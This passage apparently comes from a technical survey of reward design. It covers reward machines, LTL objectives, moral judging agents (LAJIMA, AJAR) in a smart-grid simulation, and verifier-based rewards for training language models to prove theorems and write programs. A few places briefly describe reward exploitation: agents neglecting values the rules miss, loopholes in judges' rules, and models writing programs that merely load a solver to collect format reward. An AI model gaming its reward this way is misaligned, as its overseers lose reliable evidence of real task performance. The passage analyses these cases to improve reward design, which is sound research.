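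The bolt does not guarantee compliance, either during training or afterwards. Its formulas may require something the agent cannot do, and even when the agent can comply, it maximises the sum of both rewards, so it may break a rule if doing so earns more overall. Verifying that a trained policy obeys the bolt would require modelling how the agent's actions affect the bolt's propositions, which the design otherwise avoids.

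### Tasks that need memory

A reward function that depends only on the current step cannot express every task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for each of three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of runs.

One of their examples has two states and two actions. The agent should take a different action in each state, and either assignment is acceptable. Suppose a reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal. Both actions are then optimal in both states, because each action is used in each state by one of the two policies. A policy that always picks action 1 is therefore optimal too, although the designer wanted to exclude it. The task "always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for the same reason. If all four directions are equally good in every square, the agent loses no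 reward by changing direction.

A reward machine avoids this problem for the grid if the labels include the agent's actions. It can record the agent's first direction in one of four states and then reward only moves in that direction.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function. The share that could be expressed fell as the policies within a set became more different. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function in polynomial time or reports that none exists. It solves a linear program that requires all acceptable policies to have the same return, and that return to be higher than the return of any unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.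 To use the algorithm, the designer must know the environment's transition probabilities.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three further classes of tasks that cause difficulties: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

Reward machines are also limited, because their memory is finite. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to observe the symbol A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as A. The number of As changes from run to run and has no upper limit. A reward machine would need a separate state for each possible count, and therefore infinitely many states. The paper adds counters that the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. The resulting machine for this task has two non-terminal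 states and one counter. With two counters, such a machine can simulate any computer program.

The learning problem does not shrink as much, because the agent's state now includes the counter values. Bester and colleagues keep these finite by limiting the length of a run. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the memory with a stack instead of counters.

### Goals without a deadline

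LTL, the logic from which LTLf derives, describes runs that never end. A designer can write a formula requiring that a pole always stays up or that a car eventually reaches its goal, and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that for most such formulas, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a limited amount of experience.

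This guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". For any ε and δ, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

The core of the proof is a pair of environments that an agent cannot tell apart. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has left g at least once, it can only guess. It needs at least

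N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent does not know p, so no number of samples is always enough. "Never enter the trap" is just as hard to learn as "eventually reach the goal". Yang and colleagues show that the guarantee is possible only for formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle, such as "a is true for the next two steps". They also tested several published algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

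Ordinary discounted rewards avoid the problem because rare events matter less. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, γ is 0.9 and p is 0.001. The right action is then worth only about 0.01, so an agent that picks the wrong one is still close to the optimum. Under the LTL goal, the same mistake lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0.

This is also why the theorem does not apply to reward machines with discounting. But discounting slightly changes the goal. With γ = 0.9, a route that delivers the coffee in five steps with probability 0.8 is worth 0.8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.47, while a route that always succeeds but takes ten steps is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the agent takes the less reliable route. A designer who cares mainly about whether the coffee arrives should set γ closer to 1.

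Yang and colleagues list several workarounds. A designer can set a deadline, which makes the formula finite. If the smallest transition probability in the environment is known, an algorithm can work out how long to explore. The designer can also accept whatever accuracy the algorithm reaches in the time available, although the resulting bound may be worthless.

A weaker guarantee is that the agent will eventually find an optimal policy, though a designer can't use this guarantee to decide when to stop training. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves it by translating LTL formulas into rewards that the agent averages over an endless run. The translation needs a reward machine. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current step, a car that visits once and then waits forever has the same average reward as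 a car that waits forever from the start, because a single detour does not affect an infinite average. A reward machine that tracks whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one can give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one, so the car that visits once averages 1 and the car that never visits averages 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) proves the same kind of guarantee more directly. Its algorithm learns to reach a goal state by refining its estimates of the environment in stages, and any such algorithm can be turned into one for LTL.

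### Getting the machine right

An optimal policy for a reward machine does the intended task well only if the machine specifies that task well. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not generally prevent a designer from forgetting to penalise a side effect. A machine can also be too strict.

Varricchione and colleagues address machines that prescribe one way of doing a task when there are several. In their example, an agent can build an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. If a planner returns only the iron-bridge plan, a machine based on it would give no credit for a rope bridge, even if the agent were standing next to the grass. Their "maximally permissive" machine accepts every plan the planner can find, with the steps in any workable order. They prove that the best policy for this machine receives at least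 as much reward as the best policy for a machine based on any single plan. If the planner's description covers everything relevant about the environment, the policy is also optimal for the underlying task. In three crafting tasks, agents trained with these machines received more reward than those trained with single-plan machines. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions in the planner's description, but that description is usually short.

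The agent can also infer the machine from the labels and rewards it encounters. This helps when a reward signal exists but nobody knows which past events it depends on. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), earlier methods of this kind are fragile when rewards are noisy. If the same sequence of labels earns 0.9 in one run and 1.1 in the next, no machine with fixed rewards fits both. The paper therefore introduces machines whose rewards are random. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the methods they knew of in 2020 also needed a correct labelling function, so the designer still had to decide which events could matter.

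Machines built from yes-or-no formulas often reward the agent only when it finishes, so the rewards are still sparse, which is the problem shaping is meant to relieve. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses a version of LTLf in which formulas have degrees of truth, so the agent receives graded feedback throughout the run. In its experiments, these rewards worked at least as well as yes-or-no rewards, and better in some environments.

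## Rules as judges of moral values

A designer writing a reward machine for coffee delivery has to know what counts as a delivery. Moral values are harder to turn into a task. If a neighbourhood runs short of electricity, for example, nobody can write down in advance how much each household should use in every hour of the year. Chaput (2023) observes in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems* that people can often judge an action even when they don't know the correct one. A learning agent can use these judgments to find good actions by trial and error.

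Rémy Chaput, Benoît Alcaraz and their colleagues built two systems in which the reward comes from several judging agents, programs that each apply the rules for a single moral value. The first, LAJIMA, uses logic rules, and the second, AJAR, uses arguments that can defeat one another.

### Why separate judges

*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, the chapter of Chaput's doctoral thesis that describes both systems, gives several reasons for this design besides readability. Designers can write the rules for one value without thinking about the others, and can add, replace or remove a value by switching a judge on or off. Chaput considers this important because a society's ethical consensus changes.

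In *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d'agents juges symboliques*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) contrast this with agents that learn ethics from examples of human behaviour. If the examples become outdated, designers would probably have to collect new ones and retrain the agents from scratch. With judges, they can watch what the agents do, correct the rules and let the agents adapt. The designers also only have to judge the current step, because the learning algorithm accounts for later consequences, for example by learning that it is useful to store energy before a shortage.

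Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) acknowledged from the start, in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, that their design does not guarantee moral compliance and that its rules apply only to one domain.

### A neighbourhood short of electricity

Both systems train agents in a simulated local grid with a shared power source, such as a wind farm, and a connection to the national grid. Each building has its own learning agent, which decides every hour how much energy to take from the local grid, take from its battery, store, give away, buy from the national grid and sell to it. Its observations include the hour, the available energy, its battery level and how equally comfort is spread across the buildings. A building's comfort depends on how much of its energy need it meets. At about 80%, a household's comfort is 0.99 and a school's is 0.89.

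There are four judges, whose rules Chaput and colleagues summarise as follows:

| Value | Rule |
|---|---|
| Security of supply | An action that improves the building's own comfort is moral. |
| Affordability | An action that costs too much for the user's budget is immoral. |
| Inclusiveness | An action that makes comfort more equal across buildings is moral. |
| Environmental sustainability | An action that limits trade with the national grid is moral. |

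The rules conflict by design, because in most hours the simulator provides too little energy for everyone. A building that takes what it needs leaves less for its neighbours, and one that cuts back loses comfort. A building can buy the missing energy from the national grid, but this goes against sustainability and perhaps affordability. During a few hours, there is more energy than the buildings need, so they can build up reserves.

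### LAJIMA: a grade for each part of an action

LAJIMA stands for "Logic-based Agents for JudgIng Morally-embedded Actions". It adapts Ethicaa, an earlier platform whose agents use moral rules to choose their own actions and to judge those of others. LAJIMA keeps only the part that evaluates an action after the fact. At each step, every judge does the following:

1. It turns each observation into a belief, which is a symbolic fact with a number attached. A battery level of 0.27 becomes storage(0.27).
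2. It does the same for each component of the action, after scaling it to the building. A household can take up to 2,500 W, so a value of 0.78 for the first component becomes consumegrid(1950).
3. It applies its rules, written in a language similar to Prolog, to each component. For example, buying more than 100 W from the national grid defeats the value of sustainability, and buying 100 W or less supports it. A component that defeats the judge's value is immoral, one that supports it is moral, and one that does neither is neutral.
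4. It computes the share of moral grades described earlier, moral / (moral + immoral), or 0.5 if all are neutral.

The agent's reward is the average of the judges' scores. Chaput's example has two judges and an action with three components:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | moral | neutral | neutral | 1 / (1 + 0) = 1 |
| Judge 2 | immoral | immoral | moral | 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3 |

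The reward is (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 2/3.

The first judge gives the highest possible score for a single good component. This matters because some judges have very few rules. The appendix *Logic-based rules* lists only two for affordability. Selling more than 100 W supports the value, and buying more than 100 W defeats it if the building's losses exceed its budget. A building that stays within its budget therefore gets a perfect affordability score in every hour it sells more than 100 W. The sustainability judge grades the same sale as immoral because it is also trade with the national grid.

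The 100 W limit is the same for all buildings. It is 4% of the most a household can buy in an hour, but only about 0.05% of a school's maximum of 205,000 W, so a school that tries amounts at random will almost never stay below it.

### AJAR: arguments that defeat one another

A list of rules becomes hard to follow when the rules have exceptions and those exceptions have exceptions of their own. Suppose that buying a lot of energy counts against affordability unless it brings good comfort, but that good comfort doesn't justify the purchase if the building also takes too much from the local grid. *AJAR* (2023), short for "Argumentation-based Judging Agents for ethical Reinforcement learning", represents such rules as a graph in which the nodes are arguments and the arrows are attacks.

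Each judge has its own graph. Some arguments are pros, which support the verdict that the action was moral, and others are cons, which oppose it. The rest are neutral and only affect the verdict by attacking other arguments. Each argument also has a condition that determines whether it holds in the current state. If a building used 27% more than the average, the arguments "used 10% more" and "used 20% more" hold, but "used 30% more" does not. The judge deletes every argument that does not hold, along with its attacks.

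The judge must then decide which of the remaining arguments to accept. It uses a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, which disregards what the arguments say and considers only which ones attack which. The theory defines:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set attacks all of its attackers.
- A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments acceptable with respect to it.
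- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.

Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, so the judge never has to choose between competing sets of arguments. To find it, a program accepts all arguments that have no attackers, deletes everything they attack, and repeats until nothing changes. An efficient version takes time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks.

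For example, the argument "the agent used more than the average" attacks "the agent did not use too much". A third argument, "the agent had been short of energy for several steps", attacks the first. Nothing attacks the third argument, so the judge accepts it and deletes the first. This leaves "the agent did not use too much" without an attacker, so the judge accepts it too.

*Argumentation graphs*, another appendix to the thesis, shows a full judgment on affordability. A building has bought a lot of energy, but it has achieved good comfort, its finances are still positive and it has not taken too much from the local grid. The arguments about over-consumption therefore do not apply, so they cannot attack "good comfort". "Good comfort" and "positive payoff" then defeat the arguments against buying energy. This leaves two of the graph's three pros and none of its cons.

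Two arguments that attack each other form a cycle. If nothing else attacks either, the grounded extension contains neither, so neither is counted. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz's thesis, warns that cycles may lead to undesired behaviour and recommends other kinds of extension for graphs that contain them.

LAJIMA's judges use only what the agent itself observed, while AJAR's judges use the full state of the simulation, including data on other buildings. This lets AJAR's judges make comparisons with the average, but it reduces residents' privacy somewhat. Each value has a separate graph, so an argument about the environment cannot attack one about comfort. Designers can add a value without checking how its arguments interact with all the others, but conflicts between values remain unresolved until the system combines the scores by taking the average, the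 minimum or a random draw.

### Turning arguments into a number

Each judge in LAJIMA always gives six grades, one for each component, but the number of surviving arguments in AJAR varies. Chaput compares five conversion rules. In the table below, p and c are the numbers of surviving pros and cons, P and C are the numbers in the full graph, and M is the largest value of p + c so far. The scores are for a graph with P = 4, C = 5 and M = 4.

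| Rule | Formula | 3 pros, 1 con | 2 pros, 2 cons | 1 pro, 3 cons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | p / (p + c), or 0.5 if nothing survives | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| diff | p/P − c/C | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.35 |
| ratio | (p² − c²) / M | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| grad | 0.5 + 0.5 · p/P − 0.5 · c/C | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| offset | the smaller of 1 and (1 + p) / (1 + c) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The "simple" rule gives 1 whenever there are pros and no cons, so the agent gains nothing by going from three pros to four. "Diff" and "grad" score four pros higher than three, but the agent can never reach the top score if some pros can't hold at the same time. "Offset" distinguishes well between bad actions, but gives a perfect score to any action with at least as many pros as cons.

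The "ratio" formula appears to contain a mistake. With three pros, no cons and M = 3, it gives 9/3 = 3, although Chaput discusses its results as fractions such as 1/2 and 1/3. The published program, *Source code for ajar.judgment*, has the same formula, so this is not just a misprint in the thesis. Both versions compute p + c but use it only to update M. Dividing by p + c as well would give (p − c) / M, which always lies between −1 and 1 and is probably what the designers intended.

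The error can shift the balance between values. All judges in the program share the same M. If M is 6, a judge with six surviving pros and no cons gives a score of 6, while one with two pros and no cons gives 0.67. Values with large graphs can then dominate the average.

### What the agents learned

Chaput tested both systems on a grid of 26 buildings (20 households, five offices and a school) and on one of 101 (80 households, 20 offices and a school). The agents learned with two related algorithms, Q-SOM and Q-DSOM, which group similar observations and similar actions so that the agent can keep its Q-values in a table. Chaput ran each scenario ten times.

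In some scenarios, all four judges were active throughout. In others, only affordability was active at first, and sustainability joined at step 2000, inclusiveness at step 4000 and security of supply at step 6000. A third group began with all four judges and lost the other three at the same steps, leaving only affordability. LAJIMA also had scenarios with a single judge. Each run's score was the average reward across all agents at the end.

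With LAJIMA, the agents scored close to 1 when affordability or security of supply was the only value, and about 0.5 for inclusiveness. With AJAR, they scored above 0.9 in every scenario, whichever conversion rule and method of combining the judges were used.

These scores show that the agents learned to earn the reward. Chaput also wanted to find out whether the reward leads to behaviour that matches the moral values, but the scores cannot show this because they are that same reward. If a rule misses something important, the agent can neglect it without losing reward. A direct test would have been possible, since the simulator already calculates how equal the buildings' comfort is and how many buildings fall below half the median. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the final chapter of the thesis, proposes a test with people. Evaluators would read descriptions of actions by a human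 and by a machine, and the machine would pass if they did not pick it as the less moral one significantly more often than the human.

The score of 0.5 for inclusiveness is hard to interpret even as a measure of learning, because LAJIMA gives 0.5 to any action the judge's rules do not cover. An agent could therefore get this score without doing anything for equality. Chaput and colleagues ran LAJIMA 20 times for 10,000 steps. With all four judges active, the average reward rose at first but dropped towards the end, largely because of inclusiveness. They could not tell whether the learning algorithm or the rules caused the drop, but noted that inclusiveness had the most rules.

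AJAR's higher scores don't show that arguments work better than logic rules, because the two systems also differ in their rules, their information and how they compute the score. The thesis's final chapter acknowledges that LAJIMA's rules may have been too naive, and finds no theoretical difference between what logic and argumentation can express.

Comparisons between AJAR's conversion rules have the same weakness. Chaput reports slightly higher rewards with "offset", "grad" and "simple". But "grad" is a rescaled version of "diff", equal to 0.5 + 0.5 × diff. In runs of a fixed length, both rules have the same best policy, and "grad" gives a higher number for every action that is less than perfect. Part of the reported advantage therefore comes from the rescaling.

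Chaput also concludes that LAJIMA scales to larger grids, because a statistical test found no significant difference between grids of about 26 and 100 buildings (p = 0.74). The later experiments gave a similar result (p = 0.83). But data that do not rule out a difference of zero may not rule out a large difference either. To support the claim, the researchers needed to set the largest difference they considered harmless and show that the true difference was probably smaller. Even then, the result would only cover those two sizes. In an earlier part of the thesis, where the rewards were ordinary formulas, agents did have more difficulty learning in larger groups.

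The evidence that agents adapt to new judges is somewhat better. In the later experiments, the agents learned to respect sustainability after its judge was added, even though they received only the combined reward. They also did slightly better on inclusiveness when the judges were added one at a time than when all four were active from the start. But these experiments switched whole judges on and off, and did not test the effect of editing a rule inside a judge.

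No other research group's system provides a direct comparison. Vishwanath and colleagues consider the smart grid one of only two moderately sophisticated simulations in their review. They found that research teams rarely shared test environments and generally compared their systems with agents that had no ethical component.

### The threshold problem

Symbolic verdicts often stay the same when the agent improves. Suppose a rule classifies an action as moral if the building uses at most 10% more energy than the average. An agent that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% has improved a lot, but it gets the same verdict as before. Because the reward doesn't reflect this improvement, the agent may well try something else instead of continuing in the same direction.

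Chaput, who raises this objection himself, notes that a formula avoids the problem. If the average is 1,000 W, the limit is 1,100 W, and a reward of 1,100 minus consumption rises from −100 to −20 as the agent improves. (The thesis prints this formula with the opposite sign, which would reward higher consumption.)

AJAR reduces the problem by using several thresholds. With separate arguments for 10%, 20% and 30%, the agent's reward changes when its excess falls from 22% to 19%, but not when it falls from 19% to 12%. Adding more arguments would make the steps smaller, but the graph would be larger and harder to read.

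Chaput suggests two remedies but tested neither. One is fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. For example, "uses too much" could be false up to an excess of 10% and fully true from 30%, with its degree of truth rising linearly in between. That degree would be 0.5 at an excess of 20% and 0.1 at 12%, so a penalty based on it would shrink as the agent improves. The graded version of LTLf works on the same principle.

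The other remedy is to give arguments weights. A weak attack would then reduce an argument's weight instead of deleting it, and the reward could be the total weight of the surviving pros minus that of the cons. An agent that did well but not well enough would get partial credit. But if the weights of the attacking arguments are to reflect the size of the excess, the designer has to specify how, which means writing a numerical function again. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit use machine learning to estimate the weights of moral reasons, which would spare designers from setting each one by hand.

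Sometimes a rule's author doesn't want a smooth reward. If a limit is strict, as with a fuse that blows at a certain load, exceeding it slightly may be as bad as exceeding it by a lot. Giving smaller violations a smaller penalty still helps guide the agent toward the limit, but it also gives the agent less reason to avoid them.

### Can people read the rules?

Much of the case for judges rests on their intelligibility. Chaput and colleagues call this crucial for human oversight but acknowledge that their experiments did not evaluate it. The thesis chapter likewise leaves the comparison between rules and graphs to future studies with users.

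The chapter discusses Mycin, an early medical expert system that could show doctors which rules had led to its advice. Doctors still found it hard to understand and to extend with their own knowledge. Chaput uses this example to argue for graphs, where readers can see which argument defeats which. But Mycin's rules were similar to LAJIMA's, so the example also casts doubt on the claim that logic rules are easy for non-experts to read.

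AJAR's records may be more useful to its developers. According to *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, part of the program's documentation, each judge records how often every argument survives. After a run, a developer can look up which arguments produced a high reward. If the agent has found a loophole, the developer can add an argument that attacks those arguments, but someone still has to recognise the behaviour as a loophole first.

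## Proof checkers and solvers as judges of language models

People can dispute the rules that Chaput's judges apply, and no experiment can settle whether a building took a fair share of energy. Proofs are easier to judge, because a program can check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Researchers who train language models to write proofs, programs or plans therefore often use a checking program to supply the reward.

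The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction becomes the reward. *RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reward model is a black box that may be wrong, that comparisons are expensive to collect, and that one number for a long answer does not show where the mistake is. It proposes using compilers, theorem provers and similar tools instead.

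The main argument for these tools is soundness. A sound tool never accepts an output that violates the property it checks, however much the model trains against it. But the property may be narrow. A compiler establishes only that a program is well formed, and a test suite only that it gives the right output for the inputs tried. Jha and colleagues rely on tests because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program matches its description.

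### From answers to updates

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The policy is the model's probability for each possible next token. Researchers can also treat the whole answer as a single action, which suits tools that can only check finished answers.

Many of these systems learn with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, which receive rewards r₁, …, r_G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

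Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes four proofs and only the first is valid, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the valid proof an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training makes every token of the valid proof more likely and the tokens of the other three less likely. PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean for this.

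To prevent large jumps, GRPO maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm has no reason to raise a token's probability by more than 20% in one round of updates.

### Pass or fail

Lean is a programming language and proof checker for mathematics. A Lean proof starts with the theorem as a goal and applies commands, called tactics, that reduce it to simpler goals until none are left. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple rule to turn Lean's verdict into a reward. A proof earns a fixed positive reward if Lean accepts all of it, and a fixed penalty if it fails because of an error or a timeout.

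Two existing provers were tested on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems stated in formal language. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts passed.

| Starting model | Before | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-v1.5-SFT | 48.2% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.6% | 58.2% | 59.8% |

Lean's verdicts thus added 1.7 and 1.6 percentage points, less than the researchers had hoped. The scores are useful for comparing rewards but are a poor measure of what AI can prove today. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's Claude produced in eleven days.

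A pass-or-fail reward teaches the model nothing when its attempts at a theorem all fail or all succeed, because training uses each score's difference from the mean, which is then 0. Leanabell-Prover trained only on theorems that the model had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts, which makes such cases rare but excludes the hardest theorems.

Now suppose the tool gives partial credit for verified steps, and the four failed proofs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, and the differences from it are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. Training then makes the fourth proof more likely and the first less likely, although neither is valid.

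Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.14, would turn them into −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06 would give exactly the same advantages, so a trivial difference would count as much as a large one. Jana and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide, because scores vary little within most of their groups and division would amplify the noisiest groups.

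### Error messages as rewards

A compiler that rejects a program also reports which line is wrong. Jha and colleagues call such evidence a certificate and convert it into a separate reward for each token. In their first task, a model translates pseudo-code into the programming language C++. Each token earns

- 0 if the compiler finds an error in its line,
- 1 + r otherwise, where r is the share of tests the program passes, or 0 if it does not compile.

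If a ten-line program has an error in line 7, the tokens in that line get a reward of 0 and all others get 1. If the program compiles and passes three of four tests, every token gets 1.75.

They also trained models on three chemistry tasks and on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For chemistry, a software library located errors in the notation for molecules, and a further check penalised errors such as a predicted reaction product with atoms that the starting materials lack. A computer algebra system checked the arithmetic in the game. The table compares these token-level rewards with a single pass-or-fail reward per answer.

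| Task | Model | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Pass or fail | Token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-code to C++ | CodeGemma 2B | tests passed | 9.9% | 24.7% | 41.3% |
| Description to molecule | Mistral 7B | exact match | 1.1% | 4.0% | 13.6% |
| Predicting a reaction's product | Mistral 7B | exact match | 7.2% | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| Finding the starting materials | Mistral 7B | exact match | 23.3% | 28.5% | 32.1% |
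| Game of 24 | Llama 2 7B | games solved | 1% | 1% | 26% |

The C++ comparison is not quite fair because the pass-or-fail reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while the token-level reward also included the test results. Some of the gain may therefore come from rewarding programs that pass tests rather than from locating errors. The chemistry results are more convincing because exact matches increased even though the reward never compared the model's molecule with the correct one.

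Like other bonuses that repeat at every step, these token rewards can favour longer outputs, but this matters less here because the pseudo-code largely determines the number of lines.

### Verdicts on single proof steps

Lean can report on each tactic as well as on the whole proof. A tactic without an error is a valid step, even if it does not bring the proof closer to completion. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give each tactic a score φ:

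- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof,
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error,
- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it.

Later tactics count as wrong because the model wrote them on top of an invalid step. The tactic's score then joins the usual GRPO advantage:

A = A_outcome + (φ − share of proofs in the group that pass)

The second term applies only to the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic and so determines what follows.

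Suppose a proof has five tactics and the third contains an error. If every proof in the group fails, the second term is −0.05 for the first two tactics and −0.1 for the other three. Training discourages all five, but the two valid ones only half as much. If half the group passes, the values become −0.55 and −0.6, which are nearly equal. The distinction between valid and invalid steps therefore matters most for hard theorems, where most attempts fail. A valid step in a failed proof never gets a positive score, so the model isn't rewarded for padding the proof with correct but useless steps.

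Kim and Yun interpret their scores as approximate potential-based shaping, where the potential is the probability that a partial proof can still be completed. Because the shaping is only approximate, the guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply.

They trained two provers on 10,000 theorems. These are the results for one of them, STP-Lean, on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics:

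| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Pass or fail | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Pass or fail plus tactic scores | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

Across both provers, tactic scores beat the pass-or-fail reward in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 points, though, and many of the results have standard deviations of 0.5 points or more. Changing details of the conversion rule had effects of about the same size. On MiniF2F with 64 attempts, STP-Lean's score fell from 59.2% to 57.8% when every token of a tactic received the tactic's score, and to 58.2% when the rule about later tactics was removed.

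The time limit also affects the verdict. Kim and Yun stopped Lean after 15 seconds, so a valid proof that took longer to check counted as a failure. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, but limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. Kim and Yun suspect that a tighter limit teaches the model to write shorter proofs.

### Rewards for the translation

A solver works on the formal problem the model writes, so if the model mistranslates the question, the solver may correctly solve a different problem. Some recent reward functions therefore also score the translation.

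Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, train models to solve logic puzzles by writing programs that call a solver, which determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a set of conditions. The reward is the sum of four parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answer in the required format | 0.1 |
| Answer correct / "I don't know" / wrong | 1 / 0 / slightly less than −1 |
| Last program runs and uses the assigned solver | 0.1 |
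| Model's formula equivalent to the correct one | 1 |

For the last part, the solver Z3 looks for an assignment of truth values that satisfies one formula but not the other. For example, "A or B" and "A and B" differ when A is true and B is false. If no such assignment exists, the formulas are equivalent. This check needs a correct formula to compare with, and one is available because the puzzles in the benchmark, SAT-Bench, come from formulas. The penalty for wrong answers makes guessing on a yes-or-no question slightly worse than admitting ignorance.

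With this method, the model Qwen3.5-9B solved 97.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 83.5% for a baseline that rewarded only the format, the answer and a running program. Removing the equivalence reward lowered accuracy to 91.2% and the share of correct translations from 94.0% to 80.6%. Some programs then did little more than load the solver, which was enough to earn the 0.1. Leaving out the initial supervised training on solver examples reduced accuracy much more, to 54.9%. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles the model had not trained on, the full method scored 59.9% and the baseline 47.9%.

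Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, have no correct translations to compare with. Their model turns a task description into a planning language that specifies the possible actions and the goal, and a planner searches for a solution. The same model plays three roles. The Actor writes the translation, the Judge estimates the probability s that the planner will succeed, and the Editor uses the planner's error messages to make up to five repairs. The rewards are

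R_Actor = b₀ + 0.3s

R_Editor = b_T − 0.1T

where b₀ and b_T are 1 if the planner succeeds before and after the repairs, and T is the number of repairs. A success after two repairs earns the Editor 0.8, and a failure after five earns it −0.5.

The trained small model had a success rate of 70.8% on PlanBench, compared with 35.5% for an earlier method that prompts GPT-4o to write the translation. A fairer baseline is the same small model without the training, which reached 49.8% when repairing its translations with the same error messages and limit on planner calls.

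A success only means that the planner solved the translated task. When the planner's verdict was the only reward, the success rate was 39.8%, but only 25.6% of tasks had a plan that was also faithful to the description, compared with 28.3% for the GPT-4o method. The full system reached 66.3%. The Judge learns only to predict the planner's verdict, so it is not obvious why it helps so much with faithfulness. The results without the Judge are also inconsistent. For one group of tasks, the paper reports a success rate of 0% in one comparison and a faithful success rate of 13% in another.

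Jana and colleagues combine partial credit for proofs with a check of the theorem itself. Their model translates a theorem and its proof from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Lean then tries to prove that the model's theorem implies a reference version and the reverse. Let v be 1 if both proofs succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The model earns

- 0.05 if Lean rejects the file,
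- 0.15 + 0.35v if the file is valid but the proof has gaps,
- 0.30 + 0.60v if the proof is complete.

An unfinished proof of the right theorem receives a reward of 0.50, more than the 0.30 for a finished proof of an unrelated theorem. A complete proof of the right theorem also receives a bonus of up to 0.10 if its length is close to the reference proof's. On 771 research-level theorems, the share that the system translated and proved correctly within four attempts rose from 22.6% to 36.7%. Between these two results, the model also went through a separate fine-tuning stage and the software around it changed, so the reward may account for only part of the gain.

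### Written rules graded by a language model

A proof checker cannot determine whether a refusal is polite or medical advice is complete. To judge these qualities, developers write rules in ordinary language and have another language model apply them.

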